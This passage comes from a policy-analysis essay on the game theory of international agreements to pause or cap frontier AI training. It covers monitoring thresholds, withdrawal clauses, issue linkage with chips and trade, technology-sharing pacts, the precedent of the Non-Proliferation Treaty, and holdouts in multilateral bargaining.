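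Beliefs about risk have an even larger effect, and an agreement can fail because a race seems either too dangerous or not dangerous enough. In Gan's own simulation, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the pause is worth less and cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

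Governments may also want more than deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10% with a 12-month window, the monitoring level m would have to be 0.19, over three times the most either state would accept.

### More evenly matched states, and more of them

The follower in the main example has far less computing power than the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to erase a six-month lag. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.086, which is above the limit of 0.0556. If monitoring cost half as much, the leader and this follower could start a pause,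 but Gan's formula for the catch-up time implies that the pause would last only about five months.

Gan's model covers two countries, so the following extension to n states is new rather than a result of the paper. Suppose that all the states agree on one monitoring intensity, each pays its own share of the cost, and a timely discovery sends them all back to the race. If b_i, g_i, w_i and k_i are the values for state i, an agreement requires

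highest value of ln(b_i/g_i) / w_i ≤ lowest value of g_i / k_i.

The left side is a maximum over the states and the right side is a minimum. Adding a state cannot lower a maximum or raise a minimum, so if the other states' payoffs stay the same, a new state can narrow the range of acceptable monitoring but not widen it.

Suppose A and B have the payoffs in the table and C joins them. C gains 1.0 from cooperation and 1.5 from a breakout, and its window is 18 months because it is further behind. Deterring C takes only 0.0225, less than B requires. But C will accept at most 1.0/27, or 0.0370, so the range shrinks from 0.0319–0.0556 to 0.0319–0.0370. B's critical window rises to 10.3 months, and the agreement ends just before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. A state that poses little threat can therefore shorten the agreement because it values the agreement less.

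If C instead had a six-month lag, the same payoffs as the others and as much computing power as A, its 4.4-month window would rule out the agreement. Leaving C out wouldn't solve the problem, because C could then train openly.

The range can widen if C's membership changes what the others gain. If the pause becomes safer and g rises from 1.5 to 1.8 for A and B, the critical window for B falls from 10.3 months to 5.4, even if C still limits the amount of monitoring. Side payments can also help, because the limit then depends on the total gain divided by the total cost. The limit is 4/81, or 0.0494, if C gains 1.0. It would be 0.068 if C gained 2.5, which is higher than the limit for A and B without C.

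Whether a three-state pause is possible could also depend on how inspections are organised. If the three states share one inspectorate and split its costs, each may still pay about 27 per unit. If each state sends its own inspectors to both rivals, its cost doubles to 54. A and B would then accept at most 0.0278, which is below the 0.0319 needed to deter cheating.

### What inspectors might learn

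Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan cites this argument, but in Gan's model monitoring only uses up resources and does not threaten security.

The Soviet Union's refusal of inspections shows how much the risk of spying can matter. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that the United States would use inspections to spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that you can't stop a mouse from going for the cheese, according to *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*. This is also a commitment problem, because the inspecting state can't prove that it will ignore what it sees.

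In Gan's example, the security cost would be added to the 27 per unit of monitoring. An extra 10 would end the agreement around month 9 instead of month 18.9, and an extra cost of more than 20 would rule out an agreement from the start. Real security costs might not rise so smoothly, since a single visit could reveal a laboratory's most valuable method.

Leaks could also shorten the response window. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If inspectors took the leader's ideas home, the follower would probably catch up sooner, and the leader would need still more monitoring to feel safe. The most useful verification methods therefore confirm what a data centre is doing while revealing little about how it does it.

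How much intrusion states tolerate depends partly on how frightened they are. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Evidence of danger from AI could similarly lead governments to accept inspections they would refuse today.

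### How a way out affects signing

A government may also hesitate to sign because its view of AI could change. Finke considers a treaty between NATO's members and China that caps training computation, and distinguishes two kinds of condition for loosening or ending it. A relaxation condition raises the cap when the signatories meet it, for example after enough progress in safety research. A termination condition ends the agreement.

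States are likely to want a plausible exit, because their assessments of AI change faster than their assessments in most other areas of policy. Suppose state A thinks a cap has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to it and a 40% chance of being worth −4. If A can never leave, signing is worth 1.2 − 1.6, or −0.4, so it refuses. If A can return to the race without loss once it learns which value is right, signing is worth 1.2. If a notice period means A bears a quarter of the possible loss before it can leave, signing is still worth 0.8.

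But B can leave too. If B stays with probability q when A wants the cap to continue, and A gets 0 if B leaves, signing is worth 1.2q − 0.4 to A, which is positive only if q is above one third. An easy exit therefore makes a state more willing to sign because it can leave, but less willing because the others can too, and some of them might leave to benefit from the restraint of those that remain.

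Finke recommends an initial treaty term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the signatories would then have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. They could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Letting an expert council decide on its own when to relax the cap would make states less willing to sign, because the council might weigh the risks differently from their governments.

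The notice period is based on how quickly a state outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories need to be able to resume training within that time. If no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Withdrawal clauses in past treaties have caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawal that many other members don't recognise.

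Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret training if the departing state must observe the cap during the notice period, because the other states then have four months to prepare and can restart training when it does. A state that can leave legally also has less reason to cheat, although announcing its departure means giving up the head start that makes cheating attractive.

A five-year term is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline. The two aren't directly comparable, because Gan models a complete pause, while Finke models a cap that still allows smaller training runs. Still, if chips keep accumulating, monitoring that deters cheating in the first year may not deter it in the fourth. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart.

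According to Fearon's 1998 argument, a shorter treaty period should make the initial bargaining easier because less depends on the terms. But it also brings the next negotiation closer. If the cap lapses unless everyone renews it, a state can improve its fallback by building data centres while the treaty is in force, just as it could before the first talks. Its rival could foresee this and refuse to sign the first treaty without limits on new data centres or compensation in advance.

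## Linking AI limits to other issues

Governments can negotiate a training limit together with chips, tariffs or minerals, so that a state that loses on one issue gains on another. This practice, called issue linkage, can compensate states without money. In *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the theory, Conconi (2018) observed that cash payments could in principle make many more international agreements possible, but that governments rarely use them.

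### How a second issue can create a zone of agreement

In the example with three states, a cap on all of them is worth +4 to A, +3 to B and −1 to C, so C refuses. Suppose A also offers C access to advanced chips. This lowers A's payoff by 1, because A gives up some control over who holds the chips. It raises C's payoff by 2 and doesn't affect B's.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all three | +4 | +3 | −1 | +6 |
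| Chip access for C | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | +1 | +7 |

All three states now do better than in a race. A and B also do better than if they capped only themselves, which would give them 2 and 1. The total rises from 6 to 7 because C values the chips more than A values withholding them, whereas cash only moves value between states.

Linkage can work even when the exchange is wasteful. If A lost 1.5 by supplying the chips and C gained only 1.2 from them, A, B and C would get 2.5, 3 and 0.2. All three would sign, although a cash payment would leave them more to share. B would still get 3 without giving anything up, so A might reasonably ask it to contribute.

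Linking two issues can also produce a deal when neither would on its own. Suppose A is a leader that would rather race, so a cap is worth −1 to A and +3 to B. A also needs minerals that B controls, and a guaranteed supply would be worth +2 to A and −1 to B. A would refuse the cap alone and B would refuse the guarantee alone, but the two together are worth +1 to A and +2 to B. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, analysed such deals with the economic theory of exchange.

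The swap works because the two states differ over which issue matters more. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) notes this condition in earlier research on linkage. Let s be the size of the minerals guarantee, where 1 is the amount just described. A accepts if 2s ≥ 1 and B accepts if 3 ≥ s, so any s from 0.5 to 3 works for both. If a guarantee of size 1 made B lose 6 instead of 1, B would accept only if 3 ≥ 6s. Each state would then care twice as much about the minerals as about the cap, so only s = 0.5 would satisfy both, and neither would gain anything.

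### How a second issue can destroy one

Adding an issue can also ruin a deal that would have worked alone. The cap on A and B is worth +2 to A and +1 to B. Suppose A insists that the treaty also settle a territorial dispute in a way that is worth +1 to A and −5 to B. The package is then worth +3 to A and −4 to B, for a total of −1, so no side payment can make both states better off.

If B lost only 3 from the settlement, the package would be worth +3 to A and −2 to B, and A could make it acceptable to both by paying B between 2 and 3. In general, when side payments are allowed, a deal can remain acceptable to all parties after a new issue is added only if the original surplus plus the issue's total value is at least zero. In the original example, that sum is 3 − 4 = −1, so no side payment could make the package acceptable to both.

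A might insist on including the dispute anyway, because it misjudges how much B minds or because its parliament won't ratify a treaty that leaves the dispute open. The remedy is to take the dispute out again. Roger Fisher, whose 1964 essay on "fractionating conflict" Sebenius cites, recommended breaking large conflicts into smaller issues for this sort of reason.

Governments may also disagree about whether to link issues, because the order of the talks affects their bargaining positions. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and global pollution. A country that exports polluting goods wants to settle free trade first, because free trade commits it to polluting more and so strengthens its position in the later talks on pollution.

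Chip access works in a similar way. If A grants it first, C already has its gain of 2 when it considers the cap, and it refuses the cap because that is worth −1 to C. A therefore wants to negotiate both as a single package, while C would rather have the chips first and discuss the cap later.

### Offsets, threats and enforcement

The economist Giovanni Maggi sorted linkages into three kinds in a 2016 review, which Conconi summarises. Negotiation linkage means settling several issues in one bargain, as in the examples so far. Participation linkage means threatening sanctions on one issue to make a state join an agreement on another. Enforcement linkage means responding to a violation on one issue with penalties on another.

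A threat can get a state to sign the same agreement as an offer would, but it leaves the state worse off than before the talks. Suppose C already buys the chips, and A threatens to cut them off unless C accepts the cap. C signs because it would lose 1 under the cap but 2 without the chips. Tollison and Willett thought most widely publicised proposals for linkage in their day were attempts of this kind to extend power from one area into another.

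Whether A is making an offer or a threat depends on the starting point, which A can change. It could cut off C's supply and then offer to restore it. Conconi reports a similar result from Nuno Limão's work on regional trade agreements. A large country may raise its tariffs on outsiders to make a low tariff more valuable to its partner, and then demand more from the partner in return. Whatever its purpose, the US chip rule of November 2026 lets Washington offer exemptions to states in C's position.

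Coercive linkage is unreliable. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports laboratory experiments that tied cooperation on trade to cooperation on a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute. The link helped or hurt depending on how large the gains from trade were relative to those from the public good.

Enforcement linkage concerns whether states comply after they have signed. Suppose a state would gain 5 by cheating on the training cap and lose 4 in future cooperation, while cheating on a separate trade agreement would gain it 2 and lose it 5. If the agreements are enforced separately, it cheats on the cap and keeps the trade agreement. If any violation ended both agreements, cheating on both would gain it 7 and lose it 9, so it would keep both.

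A state would lose more by cheating on the trade agreement than is needed to deter it, and linking the agreements uses the excess to help enforce the cap. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this reallocating slack enforcement power. If the second agreement had the same gains and losses as the cap, cheating on both would gain 10 and lose 8, and linking them would change nothing. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston proved a general version of this result for firms that collude in several markets, according to Conconi. Linking could also cause a weak trade agreement to fail. If the state would lose 2.5 instead of 5 by cheating on trade, it would gain 7 and lose 6.5 by breaking both agreements, although it would have kept the trade agreement on its own.

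Linked penalties could reduce the monitoring that a pause needs. In Gan's example, inspectors must have about a 32% chance of catching the follower within its 12-month window. Suppose a state that they catch in time also loses trade worth 0.5. The required chance falls to 26%, and the least monitoring that deters cheating falls from 0.0319 to

ln((2.2 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5)) / 12 = 0.0250.

The critical window then falls from 6.89 months to 5.4, so the pause could last beyond month 24 instead of ending at month 18.9. This assumes that the other state would cut off trade even though that would probably hurt its own companies. Linking trade to the training limits also means that a false accusation about training could start a trade war.

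### Sharing technology instead of paying

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a linkage designed for technology races. A leading state shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which stops its own research in return. The race is for transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to change both states' strategic positions. The laggard gives up its chance of developing it first, while the leader keeps working towards it.

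In each period of the model, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery. Any new discovery by the more advanced state, the leader, may be the breakthrough. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the pact, each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both states return to racing permanently.

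In the paper's main numerical example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if only the leader knows it, and 0.45 to each state if both do. Sharing it therefore moves 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard. The laggard also saves the cost of its research, and each state avoids an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period from that research. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

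| Leader's head start | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | would share | prefers to race | race |
| 2 discoveries | would share | would stop research | pact |
| 3 or more | refuses to share | would stop research | race |

Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect", in which the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A laggard three discoveries behind would accept the pact, but the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

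The effect of a larger gap depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even without a pact, so a larger gap always helps, but if they are worth a great deal, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If coming second means losing 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap, the laggard would accept the pact but the leader would have so much less to fear from a race that it wouldn't share.

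Payments to the laggard can unravel, though they seem simpler than linking issues. If the laggard stops research while the leader continues, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing just before the payments stopped. The leader can foresee that too, so it would stop paying a step earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

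Sharing avoids this problem because the gap stays constant and the laggard's threat to resume research stays credible. Sharing's advantage over payment is greatest when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In some cases, though, only payment works, and the widening gap then makes it less likely that an unexpected event will tempt the laggard back into the race.

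The pact can survive some secrecy in two extensions of the model, each of which hides information from only one of the two states. In the first, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard may still comply if accidents would do a lot of damage or the breakthrough is far away, because it gets the leader's discoveries without paying for research. In the second, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This pact can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new for a while from one that is cheating.

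The pact restricts only the laggard, so it would not limit the leader's frontier training. China would have to accept that the United States will get to transformative AI first. C would find such terms easier to accept because it has little chance of getting there first. But C also poses little threat, so the leader's main reason to share would be to prevent accidents in C's laboratories.

The technology-sharing pact also works better with a treaty that slows the leader than with a full pause. A leader that has stopped making discoveries can share only what it already knows, and if it is two discoveries ahead, two transfers would eliminate its lead.

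Someone would also have to decide what counts as one discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for this kind of exchange is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA in the title of *The IAEA Solution*) helps to carry out. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between states that had them and states that didn't. Some of these states were close to building a bomb, so both superpowers wanted them to sign.

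Washington and Moscow began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. States that gave up nuclear weapons would accept inspections, but under Article III these must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The final treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, also commits the nuclear powers to disarm but sets no deadline.

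The historian Dane Swango disputed the view that the treaty was a bargain, arguing that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons and was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. But he also recorded that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they couldn't join a discriminatory system without something in return. This suggests that the promise of help mattered to the states that had to give something up, whatever the United States intended.

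The results seem good. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade, but Stafford and Trager count nine today, out of about 40 that could build the weapons. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed, since a state protected by a superpower has less need of its own bomb.

Help with civilian nuclear technology may have worked against the purpose of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several studies found that states that received such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join, because most major suppliers made membership a condition of help after India's nuclear test in 1974. Help that comes with membership and inspections may therefore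 have a different effect from help alone.

The nuclear powers were slow to keep their side of the bargain. The two superpowers kept adding long-range warheads until the late 1980s, about 20 years after they had promised to work towards disarmament. In 1991 they signed the treaty that brought each of them down to about 6,000 deployed warheads.

Many states without nuclear weapons still consider the disarmament pledge unfulfilled. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Developing countries have also complained that export controls hold back the civilian technology they were promised.

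The nuclear treaty set no deadline for disarmament, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to sign but harder for the other states to prove that anyone had broken it. States in C's position could reasonably take this as a warning. They would give up frontier training as soon as they signed, while the benefits and any further restraint promised by A and B would come later. C could ask for benefits that arrive in stages alongside its own obligations, or for the right to leave if A and B miss a deadline.

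### What states could put in a package

The benefits states might offer in exchange for a training limit differ in how easily the giver can withdraw them and in whether they help the recipient break the limit.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient train? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Only future deliveries | Yes, directly |
| Use of AI models over the internet | Yes, at once | Somewhat, if the recipient copies them |
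| Lower tariffs | Yes | Not directly |
| Mineral supplies | Only future deliveries | A little, through manufacturing |
| Security guarantee | Yes, but other allies would notice | No |

A benefit that the giver can cut off helps to enforce the treaty, but the recipient has to worry that the giver will cut it off for some other reason. Chips already in the recipient's data centres are harder to take back, which reduces that worry but puts the giver at greater risk if the recipient breaks the treaty.

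The danger can be large enough to undo the agreement. In the earlier extension of Gan's model to three states, C had a response window of 18 months, and a monitoring level of 0.0225 was enough to deter it. If extra chips cut C's window to 10 months, deterring it would take 0.0405, more than the 0.0370 that C will accept. The agreement would then fail unless the threat of losing future chips was enough to stop C from cheating. A could instead let C use processors in A's own data centres, where A can see what C runs on them.

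Access to finished models poses less risk because C can use them without learning how to build them. Stafford and Trager mention it as an alternative form of compensation. In their model it would probably work like a payment, because C gets no closer to the frontier. C's threat to resume research therefore weakens as A advances, and A may eventually cut off the access.

A state that can cheaply copy the performance of leading AI models has less reason to accept a cap in return for access, and wider access would make copying easier. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese organisations of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models in this way. C may also have other suppliers, such as the shared cloud platform that Xi has proposed to the BRICS countries.

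Tariffs are easier to adjust, and the European Union already ties them to unrelated promises. Under its GSP+ scheme, as Conconi explains, vulnerable developing countries pay lower tariffs if they ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring of how they carry them out. The EU can also withdraw tariff preferences from a country that breaks certain rules, such as those against forced labour. A similar scheme could reward states in C's position for keeping below a training cap and admitting inspectors.

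It would be less useful between A and B, because neither depends on the other's goodwill as a small exporter does, and each could retaliate. Trading minerals for chips may suit them better, because China is a major source of rare earths and the United States and its partners control most of the technology for advanced chips. Each could then stop future deliveries if the other broke the deal. But each side also values its control over these supplies as protection against the other, so it may demand large concessions before giving it up.

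Security guarantees suit A's allies. A state that fears a hostile neighbour might stop frontier training if A promised to defend it, much as some states under American protection went without nuclear weapons. A guarantee from A is worth little to B, which sees A as the main threat.

### From Geneva to the 2026 summits

The US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024 raised the possibility of a trade between AI limits and chips, but the two sides didn't make one. Xi and Biden had authorised the talks after their governments discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

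There are at least two possible reasons Beijing complained about the chip controls. It may have been willing to accept some restraint on AI in exchange for access to chips, or it may have had little interest in AI risk and preferred to talk about something else. The reported accounts don't mention an offer of such an exchange, so they show only that China cared more about the controls than about the risk. That difference in priorities makes a trade possible, but it doesn't show that either side wanted one.

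Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was as indifferent as it claimed. He told the newspaper that some leaders of China's top AI laboratories say they may never catch up. The article describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing obtains concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization, a deal that Washington later thought had disadvantaged American companies.

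Linking AI limits to other issues gives a state a reason to exaggerate how much a cap would hurt it. If state C can persuade the United States that its loss from the cap is 3 units rather than 1, the United States may offer more chips than C needs to accept the cap. If the United States expects exaggeration, it may then refuse a fair request.

The September 2026 summit produced the AI dialogue and incident channel, along with plans for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, an investment board and further work on American worries about rare earth supplies (Infocom, 2026). Infocom's account doesn't describe any of these as given in exchange for another. Leaders usually save up several announcements for a summit, so announcing these together is weak evidence that one was exchanged for another. Better evidence would be a text that makes one commitment conditional on another,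 or a record that one side refused an item until it got something else.

Washington tightened its chip rule in November, during the week Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which suggests that chip controls and AI limits are on separate tracks. Amodei's September proposal didn't offer China chip access in exchange for limits either. It combined a slowdown with keeping advanced chips out of China, so Beijing would have had to accept the cap while the export controls continued to hurt it. The two sides could still trade chip access for limits later, and the controls already in force give Washington something to offer.

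### Evidence from military alliances

The best statistical evidence on linkage comes from negotiations over military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. He included negotiations that failed, because earlier work had mostly looked at signed treaties, which can't show whether a tactic makes success more likely. He compared negotiations in which someone offered trade cooperation with otherwise similar ones in which nobody did.

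The doctoral dissertation *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation* estimates that trade offers made agreement 36 percentage points more likely. After allowing for offers that historians may not have recorded, the effect is at most 23 points.

The dissertation also looked at whether linked alliances held, focusing on buffer states, which lie between two recent enemies and are dangerous to defend. Those whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies took advantage of them less often.

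The underlying records cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 succeeded. However, only 12 included an offer of trade cooperation, and another eight included an offer of aid. Before 1860, when free trade agreements were not yet popular, trade offers appear to have made agreement 51 percentage points less likely, though this estimate rests on very few cases. Adding an issue presumably helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

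It is also hard to know how far the result applies to AI. Prospective allies usually share an enemy, and trade makes both stronger against it. The parties to a training limit would include rivals, each of which might worry that chips or trade would strengthen the others. Governments may also have offered trade mainly when a deal was already likely. Poast's comparison of similar negotiations reduces this problem but can't rule out differences missing from the records. The finding is encouraging about linkage in general, but it gives little reason to expect linkage to raise the chances of an AI treaty by 36 points.

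### Why more states make a package harder to balance

If states can make unrestricted cash payments to one another, a package only needs a total gain at least equal to the sum of their reservation values. Without cash, each state's gains from the package must exceed its losses, and a concession to one state may harm another.

Suppose a fourth state, D, is C's regional rival. A cap on all four is worth +4 to A, +3 to B, −1 to C and +0.5 to D. Giving chips to either C or D lowers A's payoff by 1, raises the recipient's by 2 and lowers its rival's by 2.

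| Package | A | B | C | D | Who refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | +4 | +3 | −1 | +0.5 | C |
| Cap and chips for C | +3 | +3 | +1 | −1.5 | D |
| Cap and chips for both | +2 | +3 | −1 | +0.5 | C |

Changing the amounts doesn't help, because whatever C gains from chips, D loses, and vice versa. Their combined payoff is always −0.5, so at least one of them is below zero. Yet the cap alone produces a total payoff of 6.5 (7 − 0.5), and A could satisfy everyone by paying C slightly more than 1 in cash.

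If cash payments are impossible, A could look for a benefit that D wants and C doesn't mind. Suppose a tariff cut for D lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises D's by 2. Combined with chips for C, it gives A, B, C and D payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0.5. All four do better than in the race, but A gets no more than the 2 it would get from a cap with B alone, so it has no reason to include C and D unless B contributes.

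Each new concession also affects parties outside the original dispute. D's tariff cut might take sales from a fifth state, which would want compensation too. Other states may demand the same terms as C just because C got them. A could end up supplying chips to five states, three of which would have accepted the cap without them.

Linking issues also adds to the work of negotiating. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that Tollison and Willett shared Sebenius's concern about this added work. Conconi suggests that this is why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones.

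States can negotiate many issues as one package. In the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the World Trade Organization, governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including rules on investment and intellectual property. An AI treaty could use the same rule, but a state that disliked one part could then refuse it only by rejecting the whole package, including the cap on training.

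Negotiators can also make a package look more balanced than it is by adding promises that nobody has to keep. Conconi cites a comparison of 14 EU trade agreements with 14 American ones. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the World Trade Organization's remit, but many of their obligations were not legally enforceable. If C accepted inspections in return for an unenforceable promise of chips, it could end up with a binding cap and no way to get the chips.

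## Why each added state can block or delay agreement

States can fail to agree on a treaty that all of them would have preferred to a race. They have to find terms inside the zone of agreement, and each additional state whose consent they need is one more that could refuse. If each state independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, the chance that all accept is 0.64 for two states, 0.33 for five and 0.11 for ten. For ten states to have an 80% chance of agreeing, each would have to accept with a probability of about 0.98.

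### What this arithmetic leaves out

States' answers are rarely independent. Suppose new evidence about AI is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring, and each state accepts a cap with probability 0.95 if the evidence is alarming and 0.65 if it is reassuring. Each state still accepts 80% of the time on average. But the chance that ten states all accept is 0.31, compared with 0.11 if their answers were independent, because they tend to accept at the same times.

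Agreement is even less likely when states have opposed interests. If five states each refuse 20% of proposals, and no two refuse the same one, then no proposal is acceptable to all five. Regional rivals can get close to this when any benefit to one harms another.

Negotiators can also revise a proposal after a refusal. If every revision had the same chance of acceptance as the first offer, two states would need 1.6 rounds on average to agree, and ten would need 9.3. At six months a round, that is about nine months for two states and nearly five years for ten. Under this assumption, adding states only delays agreement, but the delay can itself prevent one if growing stocks of chips are making a pause harder to monitor.

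Real revisions should do better than chance, because negotiators learn who objected and why. But a state that expects a revised offer has a reason to refuse the current one.

### Holding out for a better share

A holdout is a state that refuses to sign unless it gets more than it needs to accept the deal. In the three-state example, C needs a payment of only 1 to accept the cap, but it can demand up to 7 if its refusal would bring back the race. Suppose there is a second state in C's position, and A and B need both signatures. If each of the two demands 4, A and B would have to pay 8, which is more than their gain of 7, so the demands block a treaty that would have left all four states better off. A and B could have paid 4 to one of the states if the other had accepted its minimum of 1.

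Every NATO member has to approve a new one. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, cite Turkey's public objection in 2022 to membership for Finland and Sweden, which expert observers read as an attempt to get concessions from the United States and other members. Finland joined in April 2023, but Sweden had to wait until March 2024. The United States approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey within days of the Turkish parliament's vote for Sweden, so Turkey seems to have gained from holding out.

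In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, each player can announce before a round of talks that it will reject anything below a certain share. The announcement binds the player with a fixed probability and otherwise lapses. A government might commit itself this way by taking a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon, or by giving its delegation narrow instructions. The players have no private information, and immediate agreement would always be best for the group.

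When agreement must be unanimous, the model always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of players grows. Efficient equilibria exist only if there are few players and their commitments are likely to bind. Binding commitments help because a state risks little by demanding too much if its announcements usually lapse, but has to be more careful if it will certainly be stuck with its demand.

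Binding demands are more likely to conflict when more states take part. Suppose every state announces a demand so large that the group can satisfy only one such demand, and each announcement independently has a 0.3 probability of binding the state that made it. The probability that no more than one announcement binds is 0.91 with two states, 0.53 with five and 0.15 with ten.

The delay disappears from the model if agreement requires fewer than all the players, even if it requires all but one. Players then compete to be included. If A and B needed only one of the two states in C's position, those two would have to undercut each other, and the price would fall towards 1. This works only for states that can replace each other, so it does not apply to A and B.

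### Taking turns with three or more states

Two parties who take turns making offers, and who know each other's preferences, have a single predicted outcome in Rubinstein's model. That prediction fails as soon as a third party joins and all three must agree. Avner Shaked and Maria Herrero showed in the 1980s that any division of the surplus can then be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough. With n parties, the discount factor, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay, has to be above

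1 / (n − 1).

For example, suppose three states, A, B and C, are dividing a surplus of 6 and all expect C to get everything. If A instead offers B and C a share each, one of them gets 3 or less, because A has at most 6 to offer. That state refuses, because everyone now expects it to receive the whole 6 in the next round as a reward for rejecting an improper offer. With a discount factor above one half, 6 in the next round is worth more than 3 today. A therefore gains nothing by departing from the expected division, and the same reasoning applies to any other division the states might expect.

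The problem doesn't arise with two parties, because the discount factor would have to be above 1, which is impossible. With three parties it has to exceed 0.5, and with ten only 0.11. If governments discount the future at 10% a year and meet monthly, their discount factor is about 0.99. At that annual rate, rounds would have to be more than six years apart for the factor to fall to 0.5, the threshold for three states.

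Three foreign ministries seem a little unlikely to coordinate on such elaborate rewards, but the result shows that patience and the power to refuse don't determine the terms by themselves. The terms also depend on what each state expects the others to accept, and states with different expectations can keep rejecting each other's offers.

One way economists have recovered a single prediction is to assume that each party always makes the same offer and accepts the same minimum, whatever has happened before. Kultti and Vartiainen (2008), in *Bargaining with many players*, show that the game then has only one equilibrium, with immediate agreement. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10%, the first state to propose gets 2.14 of the 6 and the other two get 1.93 each. But governments do respond to earlier rounds, so the assumption removes the difficulty without giving a reason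 why it would be absent in practice.

*Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano, 1996) instead changes the rules of the talks so that a party satisfied with its share can take it and leave while the others keep bargaining. This produces a unique outcome, because the remaining parties can no longer reward a holdout by taking away what a satisfied party has accepted. *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003) gets a unique outcome from a series of two-party sessions, with one party settling and leaving in each. *Sequential Share Bargaining* still requires everyone to agree but settles the shares one after another, which also produces a unique outcome at any discount factor.

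These procedures work better for money than for a training limit. C can take a payment and leave, but it can't benefit from the added safety until A and B have stopped training. A state that paid C early would also be relying on a treaty that B might still reject.

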